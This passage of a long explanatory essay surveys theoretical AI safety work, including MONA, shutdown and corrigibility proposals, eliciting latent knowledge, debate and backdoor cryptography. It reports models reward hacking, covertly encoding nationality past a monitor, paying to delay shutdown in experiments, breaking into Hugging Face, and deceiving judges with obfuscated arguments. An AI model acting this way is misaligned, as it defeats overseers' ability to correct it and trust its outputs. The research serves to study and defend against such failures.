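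That limit applies to each decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 1% for the trader. The risk can be higher for plans with several steps. Suppose a crash would take three unusual trades in a row, and a human would make each one only once in 100 times, and all three once in a million. If each trade has the best expected score at the time, a quantilizer that chooses one trade at a time could make all three every time. Choosing among whole plans would keep the risk at one in 10,000, but someone would need a base distribution of whole plans.

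The same inequality also limits good outcomes. If a human scientist had a one in a billion chance of writing down the cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one in ten million chance. Lowering q raises the limit on the probability of very good and very bad outcomes by the same factor. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better.

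### Approval for each step

On a long task, reinforcement learning strengthens any early step that leads to a later reward, even if no human would understand or approve of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, try to break this connection. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

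The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also count the rewards that actually came later. An agent trained with MONA can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages the plan only if the overseer judges each step sensible in advance. The researchers prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to make the present step look better than it is.

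The MONA paper reports tests in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid tests and another when the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

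In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

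The researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor may have contributed little to the covert encoding in this case.

The third was a simple grid game with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game was supposed to end when the camera detected the first block falling in. But an agent could push one block in front of the camera, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first one too. The extra point made this worthwhile if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

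The overseer has to base its approval on a forecast of a step's effects, not on what happens afterward. When the researchers instead based approval on what a frozen copy of the model went on to decide about the loan, the hidden nationality signals came back. Similarly, the training of Bengio's predictor must not reward answers for their effects. MONA is less strict, because the overseer may reward a step for its likely effects.

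MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected test answers. It also doesn't address bad tendencies that a model picked up from human text. And it rules out some brilliant strategies along with the harmful ones. For example, when AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that experts at first took for a blunder and that an overseer would probably not have approved.

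Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on AI systems as of January 2025, because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. That advice is harder to justify for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Developers could at least use MONA where a hidden failure would be especially harmful, as the paper also suggests.

### The shutdown problem

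In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described the broader goal of corrigibility, which means not resisting correction, retraining or shutdown. In Thorstad's summary (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

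One early idea was to give an agent extra reward for shutting down, equal to what it would lose by stopping. If it expects 100 points for carrying on and 5 for shutting down, designers add 95 points to the shutdown option. The agent then has no reason to disable its off switch. But it also has no reason to make even a small effort to repair a broken one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be as willing to switch itself off as to carry on.

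In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that under some innocent-looking conditions, agents will often try to prevent or cause the press.

The first theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by working out what it would do later, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. If such an agent prefers that nobody press the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press. For example, suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. If the chance of a press is 50%, its future is worth 7 on average. Reducing that chance to 10% by blocking the button raises the average to 9.4,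 so the agent would give up to 2.4 to do it. If it preferred shutdown, it would try to get someone to press the button. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button, which is worrying because long projects need patience.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. When people ask an agent to stop, they give it evidence that carrying on would be bad, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer not to disobey them. Thorstad adds that an agent that sometimes disobeys isn't necessarily dangerous, giving the example of a dog that doesn't always obey but won't eat its owner.

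This is a good objection to the claim that dangerous agents will almost inevitably resist shutdown. It is less helpful to developers who suspect that training has gone wrong, because it assumes the agent has learned to care about what people want. Thornley is trying to provide a third line of defence, for agents that developers have failed both to align fully and to make reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

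### Preferences between lives of equal length

Thornley's theorems leave a narrow exception for an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down. This lack of preference is very fragile if it depends on an exact tie. For example, if carrying on and shutting down are both worth 10, one extra point for carrying on makes the agent prefer it.

But a lack of preference can persist when one option is improved, whereas a tie would break. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might sometimes choose pistachio ice cream and sometimes mint, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Their preferences are incomplete, because no single ranking covers all three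 flavours.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible futures before shutdown, of the same length. An agent that cared only about paperclips would always choose to make 1,000 paperclips in a week over making ten in a week. But it would choose at random between making ten in a week and making a million in a year. Thornley proves that, under some additional conditions, such an agent acts as though it had no influence over when it will shut down.

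*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with questions like the following. A model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when its work would score 9, for an average of 5.1. It could spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. The average would still rise to 5.5, because a late shutdown would be more likely. An agent that maximises its average score would write the script, but Thornley's agent wouldn't, because its work would score lower whether shutdown came early or late.

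To train this behaviour, developers have the agent repeat a task and pay it less for lengths it has already chosen often:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length)

On run i, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long one in all of its first four runs. A fifth long run earns 0.81 times the normal reward, while a short one earns 1.23 times the normal reward. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

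### Experiments with language models

Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this reward on simple agents that collect coins in small grids (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024). Cullen and colleagues then used it with neural networks. Depending on the training algorithm, their agents were 11% or 17% better on new grids than conventionally trained ones at collecting the coins available in the time they had chosen. The researchers think choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

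They also trained four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about when to shut down. The table gives the share of answers in which the trained models paid to delay shutdown, including in a second test where paying raised the average score only slightly.

| Model | Ordinary training | Thornley's reward | Ordinary training, small gain | Thornley's reward, small gain |
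|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The reward made the models pay to delay shutdown less often, but they still did so in most cases. Random answering alone would not explain the change, because it could not have brought Qwen's share below 50%. An earlier version of the study reported that training roughly halved the probability of paying in two smaller models. In October 2026 the researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused those results, so they reran the experiments with the order randomised.

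These models were answering questions about hypothetical shutdowns. Nobody has shown that the same training would make an agent with real tools and an unfinished task accept a shutdown more readily. The questions also stated exactly how shutdown would affect the models' scores, which an agent at work would have to figure out itself.

The design also has an alignment tax, meaning that it makes the agent less useful. In the legal example, an agent that refuses to write the script loses 0.4 points on average. Thorstad describes a grid in which pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. Thornley's agent would press it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra time. Thornley expects agents in real use to be uncertain how long they will run, so they would rarely need to choose at random. They would still refuse to give anything up for extra time,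 even when their users would gladly have done so.

### Making correction the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that developers make corrigibility an agent's only goal. If an agent also had the goal of curing cancer, for example, it would have a reason to resist anyone who stopped its research. With corrigibility as its only goal, it would work on cancer because the people in charge had asked it to, and would stop when they changed their minds.

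*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests several ways to train such an agent. Developers could devise a numerical measure of corrigibility and reward an agent for scoring well on it when interacting with simulated overseers. They could also give a language model written principles about corrigibility alone, or ask people to rate how well it defers to them and increases their control. Red-teamers would then try to provoke it into resisting.

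But an agent could exploit a flawed measure of corrigibility, as it could any other flawed reward. It is hard to define when people are freely correcting an agent and when the agent has manipulated them into approving what it does. An agent with no values except corrigibility would also help its overseers do terrible things.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to keep an agent's original goal and remove only its reason to resist updates. For each action, the agent estimates the reward it would get if it could refuse updates at no cost, then chooses the action with the highest estimate. Since the estimate already assumes that refusing is free, the agent gains nothing by spending effort to prevent an update, and it accepts updates when they come. The agent must also choose each action without considering rewards from later actions, similar to an agent trained with MONA.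 The method produced corrigible behaviour in grid games and in language models instructed to follow it.

Some of these ideas may work better together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which every action comes with an instruction to shut down or not. It combines the kind of uncertainty Russell proposes with incomplete preferences like Thornley's. It also uses non-Archimedean utilities, which let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. For example, no amount of extra profit could make up for disobeying a shutdown order.

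### Agents far more capable than their overseers

The quantilizer's bound depends only on q and the base distribution, so it applies to an agent of any ability. The drawback is that the agent can rarely do things that people would almost never do.

In the off-switch game, the agent defers less as it learns more, even if people's judgement gets no worse. An agent that knew better might be right to act, but its overseers might be unable to distinguish it from one that was equally confident and wrong.

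Approval for each step depends on how well the overseer can predict its effects. A very capable agent might do enormous damage in one step, for instance by releasing a program that nobody fully understands. Farquhar and colleagues say each step must be too small to cause unacceptable harm. A superintelligence might need steps so short that it would be very slow.

Thornley's proof allows for a capable agent but assumes that the agent keeps its incomplete preferences. Such preferences can leave it open to bad trades. It might swap a good short life for a long one, then swap the long one for a short life slightly worse than the first. A clever agent might protect itself by forming preferences between short and long lives, which would bring back the shutdown problem. Thornley replies that the agent could instead stick to a plan, such as never accepting a worse version of something it had given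 up. This is possible, but developers would have to train the agent to do that too.

### Agents that build other agents

An agent that accepts shutdown might still create another agent that doesn't. In a reply to a reader of the 2026 experiments, Thornley acknowledged that preferences only between lives of equal length don't guarantee that it won't. He thinks the danger is limited because an exact copy would have the same preferences, and because an agent that tried to build a capable successor without them would face its own alignment problem. He adds that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide the new agent in order to avoid shutdown. But it might hide the new agent for another reason, such as to keep people from undoing its work.

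A quantilizer that imitates AI engineers has a more basic problem, because building powerful AI is a normal part of their job. The bound still holds, but the base risk may be much higher than one in a million. In MONA, an overseer who understands what a new agent would do can withhold approval from a plan to build it. Russell's robot would have a reason to give a successor the same aim of satisfying people's preferences, but it might also pass on its mistaken beliefs about them. Corrigibility as the only goal looks best here, at least in theory, because that goal includes keeping successors open to correction.

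### Rules learned only approximately

Training rarely teaches a rule perfectly, and some of these designs tolerate errors much better than others. Small errors can defeat the design that uses a compensating reward to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. If the reward should be 95 points but is 94, the agent gains a point by avoiding shutdown. Thornley's design tolerates errors better, because an agent that chooses the long life 70% of the time still lacks a preference in his sense. Even so, training can fall well short of the behaviour his proof predicts, as it did with the language models.

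A quantilizer magnifies errors in its base distribution. Suppose a learned imitation of a human trader has a one in 10,000 chance of causing disaster with each decision, instead of the trader's one in a million. With q = 0.01, the upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of disaster per decision rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Russell's robot can fail if its beliefs rule out the truth. If it is wrongly certain that an action is good, it will treat any attempt to stop it as a human mistake, however many people try.

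Harms hopes that errors in an agent's corrigibility will tend to be corrected over time. Paul Christiano had earlier suggested that a nearly corrigible agent would help people find and fix its remaining flaws, and so become more corrigible. That would be a strong reason to prefer corrigibility to other goals, but whether it happens depends on which flaws remain. An agent that was slightly too slow to obey might help people fix that, but one that had learned to count reassuring its overseers as helping them might hide the flaw. Researchers could start to test this now by training small models to be corrigible except for one deliberate flaw, and seeing which flaws the models help them find.

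## What theory is still missing?

Most of the safer designs depend on ideas that nobody has fully worked out. Bengio's guardrail works only if the Predictor reports the harm it predicts. Guaranteed Safe AI needs a way to express human concepts such as "injury" in a machine's model of the world, and proofs about individual components that still hold after engineers combine them. An agent that accepts correction must build only successors that also accept it. A few small groups are working on these problems, mostly with mathematics, and have solved simplified versions of some of them.

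### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it has worked out, even when that doesn't appear in its ordinary output. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. In their example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault's locks and robot arms. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted footage shows the diamond in place.

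Suppose that under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage, the AI may have to represent both the theft and the photograph somewhere in its network. But the footage appears to show the diamond in place, so people choose the plan.

People could train a second network, a "reporter", to read the first one's internal activity and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?", but training it on cases where they know the answer would not ensure that it reports what the AI knows. A reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would believe would also get every one of those cases right. Their answers would differ only when people are fooled, and the training data contain no correctly labelled cases of that kind.

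Christiano and his colleagues tried to favour the honest reporter, for example by penalising complicated or slow reporters. For each idea, they found a plausible case in which training would still select the wrong reporter. ARC then held a public contest, which attracted 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody found a full solution. Bengio's Predictor has the same problem. Its labels separate what is true from what somebody said, but people can label a statement as true only if they can establish that it is true.

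*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the idea as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had already reported one such experiment. Mallen and Belrose trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity recovered 89% of the gap between their truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from. The result is encouraging, but Mallen and Belrose could check the classifier against answers they already knew, and nobody could check a superintelligence's knowledge that way.

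### Explaining a network without running it

ARC now works on the more basic problem of explaining a network well enough to predict its behaviour without testing it. Its researchers follow a rule never to assume that behaviour they haven't seen will resemble behaviour they have. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the rule with the question of how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors.

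Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 have the property in question. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 52% for the full set. ARC's method starts from an argument that the split should be about even, then corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 50.000002%. The difference matters for an AI that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, because a thousand good results would barely change the method's estimate for the other cases.

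ARC conjectures that methods of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling, a claim it calls the matching sampling principle. Its strongest result so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), is for networks with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, spreads and correlations of the first layer's activity. It uses those to calculate the second layer's, and continues to the output. More detailed corrections, called cumulants, describe how far the activity departs from a bell curve.

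For a network *n* neurons wide, with a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling, if the network is wide enough. In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, the kind that matter for catastrophe. For example, if a single neuron's input followed a standard bell curve and something terrible happened whenever it exceeded 6, sampling would need about a billion random inputs to find one case, but a formula gives the probability immediately.

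ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Software would monitor a powerful network as it learns, record each new piece of structure, and use the records to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate. The monitoring may have to begin at the start of training, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a finished network were scrambled that well, full access to its weights would be no more help than being able to run it.

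The random networks have learned nothing, and trained networks are much harder to explain. In comments on his post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain "even the simplest networks" to its own standard. He would consider explaining AlgZoo, a set of tiny trained networks, a huge milestone. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

A full explanation might also leave the diamond problem unsolved. Christiano expects that people could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that this probability would rise sharply when a model began trying to take over. But it would not rise if no investigation would notice the takeover. ARC would like to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reason, such as footage that shows a photograph of the diamond, but it has not yet turned that idea into a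 precise conjecture.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes the programme as depending on two bets. The first is that every behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes people in nearly everything.

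### Debate and its hidden flaws

People might also learn what a model knows by having another model argue against it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and rewarding the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose one AI gives a false result for a calculation with a million steps. Its opponent asks what the result was halfway through. If that figure is right, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The opponent challenges the half with the error and repeats the process. After about 20 rounds they reach a single step, which the judge can check.

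Irving and his colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, to show which problems a judge could settle with the help of debate. A judge with limited time who reads one written proof can settle the problems in a class called NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. In a small experiment, a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

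Real debaters are not perfect. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a liar could win by giving a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only insist that the argument was wrong somewhere, which didn't convince the judge. Irving, who described these debates to 80,000 Hours, calls this an obfuscated argument.

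For example, a quick test can show that a 1,000-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest AI claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors in two, and claims that neither half contains one. The honest AI knows that this is false but not which half to challenge. If it has to guess at each split, its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

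Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI breaks its claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Nobody knows how many important arguments are stable in this way.

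*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) says the method would also need people to give good answers as judges, and training to explore enough possible behaviour that a model couldn't quietly hold back. Even then, debate would solve only the problem of rewarding the right things. Irving also says that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, so experiments on long debates between very capable AIs are not yet possible.

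### Human concepts in a machine's world

An AI may be honest and still not share our concepts. Suppose engineers tell an AI to protect diamonds, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the AI develops a better theory of physics that has no atoms, it has to decide what in the new theory counts as carbon, and a wrong match could make it protect something worthless. "Harm" and "consent" would be much harder to match than "carbon", and most of the safer designs use words like these somewhere.

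John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks many human concepts are "natural abstractions" that almost any intelligent system would learn. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but nearly everything that matters about it from a distance depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, so an alien scientist would probably discover temperature too.

He and David Lorell made part of this precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). Someone with two records of 1,000 tosses each, from a coin with an unknown bias, can estimate the bias to within a few percentage points from either record alone. Once they know the bias, neither record helps them predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a concept has both properties, any other agent that makes the same predictions must have it too, in the sense that whatever the agent uses to explain why the two records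 resemble each other must contain the bias. If the two properties hold only approximately, the theorem still holds approximately.

There is also some evidence from real networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that different networks represent the same data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. But two agents rarely make exactly the same predictions, and a superintelligence would make better ones than people do. Nobody has a reliable way to find natural abstractions in a large network. The concept of consent may also depend more on human history than on facts that any intelligent system would need, in which case Wentworth's theorem would not guarantee that an AI has it.

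### What training teaches

A theory of learning should be able to predict whether the coin-collecting agent would learn to pursue the coin or the place where it usually was. UK AISI lists several problems that such a theory could help predict, including those caused by unfamiliar inputs or badly chosen rewards, and the appearance of a hidden optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own goal.

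Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. Some behaviours need very exact weights, while others leave plenty of room for variation. An ideal Bayesian learner, one that weighs up every possible setting, approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

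nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set.

Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a better one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution wins because it has the lower score, 169 versus 435. With 100,000 examples, the better one wins, with about 9,576 versus 10,115. The learner switches from the crude solution to the better one at around 43,000 examples, so a new ability can appear quite suddenly.

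In the coin example, both goals gave the same training score, so only λ matters. If λ were 2 lower for "go to that spot" than for "get the coin", the odds after 10,000 examples would be roughly 100 million to one in favour of the wrong goal. More examples of the same kind would increase those odds, so developers would have to move the coin during training.

Researchers at Timaeus, a group that applies this theory to AI safety, have estimated λ during the training of small language models and found that it changes in distinct stages, some of which coincide with new abilities. But Watanabe's theorems are about an ideal learner, and companies use training methods that only partly resemble it. Nobody can yet calculate λ for "is honest" and "appears honest" to predict which one a frontier model will learn.

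Training can also change a model's character in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it began to praise dictators. Irving calls such groups of related traits "personas", and says OpenAI has found good behaviour spreading similarly. He hopes a theory of personas could help developers preserve the good ones as models improve.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who looks to neuroscience for ideas about AI safety, expects the most dangerous AI to learn more like a brain than like a language model. He thinks people have inherited circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supply drives such as hunger, while most of the rest of the brain learns a model of the world and plans how to satisfy those drives. Scientists don't yet know how the inherited circuits also produce compassion. If they did, engineers might be able to build something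 similar into an AI's reward.

Byrnes's main result is a detailed hypothesis about how inherited brain circuits respond to a learned thought such as "my friend is in pain". The circuits can't interpret the thought directly, but it may trigger a faint version of the person's own reaction to pain, which they can detect. Scientists have not confirmed this, and nobody has shown that an AI with a comparable reward would become kind. People are often cruel despite having these instincts, so copying the instincts would at best give AI some of our virtues.

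### Agents that are part of the world

The standard mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But it treats itself as outside the world, like someone playing a video game. It can't represent the fact that dropping an anvil on its computer would stop it from making choices.

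Agent foundations studies what changes when an agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. This matters most when an agent builds a successor. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe, and the successor will act only if it can prove that the action is safe. The first agent then has to trust proofs it hasn't seen. Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents this in the simplest case, where both agents use the same mathematical system, because it implies that a consistent system can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but the next successor would need a still weaker one, and so on.

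In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a more flexible kind of self-trust. They proved that an algorithm can learn to trust its own future beliefs. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and sets them like market prices so that no trader with a reasonable amount of computing power can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. But it is far too slow to run on a serious problem, and it doesn't decide how to act on its beliefs.

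Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for a complete mathematical theory of agents that could be used to prove that an alignment method works. One obstacle is that an agent can't hold an exact model of a world that contains itself and other equally complicated agents. Ordinary Bayesian learning can go badly wrong when every hypothesis the agent considers is false.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows an explanation to cover only part of the world. For example, an agent might learn that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and have no idea about the others. It would then choose the action with the best guaranteed result:

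best action = the one with the highest value of min over P of E_P[reward]

where P ranges over all the probabilities that fit what it has learned. If one bet pays 10 when an unknown digit is 0 and nothing otherwise, and another always pays 4, the agent takes the 4.

Kosoy and Appel have proved that in some classes of problem, such an agent learns to do almost as well as if it had known the true partial explanation from the start. But these agents can be very cautious, and nobody has an efficient version for complicated environments. Researchers can also learn little from the theory about the networks that companies actually train. Kosoy has sketched how an AI might use the theory to infer what a person wants by looking only at the physical world, but nobody has implemented that proposal.

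### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Even a perfect theory of a single AI would not be enough, because AIs that are safe individually can be unsafe together. For example, one assistant might be allowed to read a company's secrets but not send messages, while another might be allowed to send messages but not read the secrets. Neither could leak the secrets alone, but they could do so together if the first can leave a note for the second.

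Cryptographers learned early on that a protocol that is secure on its own can fail when other protocols run alongside it. A beginner can avoid losing to both of two chess grandmasters by playing them by post and copying each one's moves to the other. An impostor can defeat some identity checks in the same way, by passing messages between two honest people. In 2001 Ran Canetti published a definition of security called universal composability. A protocol that meets this definition stays secure whatever else is running alongside it.

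The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wants results like this for AI. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. Goldwasser helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, a goal that sounded paradoxical before anyone defined it precisely. The institute plans to define safety, prove what is and isn't possible under stated assumptions, and build working examples. It has not yet settled on its research topics.

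The founders' earlier work shows what this might involve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, proved that a dishonest company could build a classifier that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing would reveal the backdoor to someone without the key.

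*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), by Kalai and two colleagues, describes a method that offers some protection against faults nobody can detect. It combines several models and favours answers that are probable under enough of them. Suppose two safe models each have a one in a billion chance of producing a piece of malicious code, and a third has a 10% chance. The combined system will almost never produce the code, even if nobody knows which model is unsafe. However, it gives no answer when the models disagree too much, and the risk can build up over repeated use. It also offers no protection if all the models share the fault, which is a serious possibility because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

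### Studying superintelligence in miniature

Resolution, the organisation Irving co-founded in 2026, brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and most of the leaders of Timaeus. It plans to work on several of these theories at once, including debate, learning theory, personas and agent foundations, because Irving doesn't know which will succeed.

The companies' evidence all comes from models below human level, so Resolution wants to build small experiments and mathematical models that reproduce specific difficulties expected above that level. The board game Go already provides an example. According to Irving, a Go program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a stronger player. A superintelligence trained against human judges might similarly become good at satisfying the judges and bad at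 the real task.

Irving also imagines saving about 1,000 versions of a small model during training, to map the points where it could turn towards good or bad behaviour. Researchers could then test different training methods on the map. They might be able to tell a company that a certain obstacle makes one method fail but not another.

A miniature can only include difficulties that somebody has thought of. Theorists didn't predict obfuscated arguments, for example. Barnes found them by watching people debate, and the mathematical account came afterwards. This supports Resolution's plan to combine theory with experiments, but it also suggests that other surprises may appear only in systems too capable to study safely.

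### Does engineering come first?

Engineers often build things long before anyone can explain them. People built steam engines before thermodynamics, and RESI's own examples, cryptography and aviation, followed the same pattern. Early aviation relied on what RESI calls "fly-fix-fly" until engineers could model turbulence. Deep learning also advanced mostly by experiment. Irving thinks this record is why AI companies do hardly any theory, and he accepts that they may be right.

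Some researchers see no need for more theory. Quintin Pope told Shapira, "I honestly think alignment has been basically solved." Experiments can improve alignment without more theory. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure by trial and error. The agents' best remedy for deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced human researchers. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper by researchers from Timaeus and elsewhere, calls for a deeper theory of how training data shape a model. It considers the objections that such a theory might be unnecessary or too difficult, and replies that people did not manage earlier dangerous technologies safely with only a shallow understanding of them.

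That reply leaves out that people gained this understanding by working out why aircraft crashed and bridges fell. The case for doing theory first is therefore much stronger for AI if some failures would leave nobody able to learn from them. Christiano adds that watching current methods fail may not suggest better ones. He thinks going from a model that breaks into Hugging Face to earn a reward to one that tries to take over a government involves greater ability but no new concept.

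Even so, he thinks most alignment work should go into a scientific understanding of existing systems, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and calls ARC's approach a backup plan. A commenter on his post thought this too generous to existing methods, arguing that most current alignment work amounts to adjusting rewards and that no technique now in use has a real chance of scaling to superintelligence. In his November interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano was more pessimistic about individual methods, saying that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

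Others doubt that researchers will produce a usable theory. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Irving that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky is an insider to theoretical work, since he helped found MIRI, which worked on agent foundations for years. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

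The theorists' record so far gives the sceptics some support, since no frontier model is known to depend on natural latents, infra-Bayesianism or ARC's estimates for its safety. But Christiano and Irving both helped to develop training from human feedback, which companies now use widely, so they know what experiments can achieve. Their case for a modest investment in theory seems sound, because even a 20% chance that existing methods will fail is large, and few people are working on alternatives. Theory could also help without completely guaranteeing safety. For example, a proof that some training method must fail when its judges are weaker than the model would give companies a reason to drop the method before they used it on a superintelligence.

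## What would a safer design cost, and who would build it?

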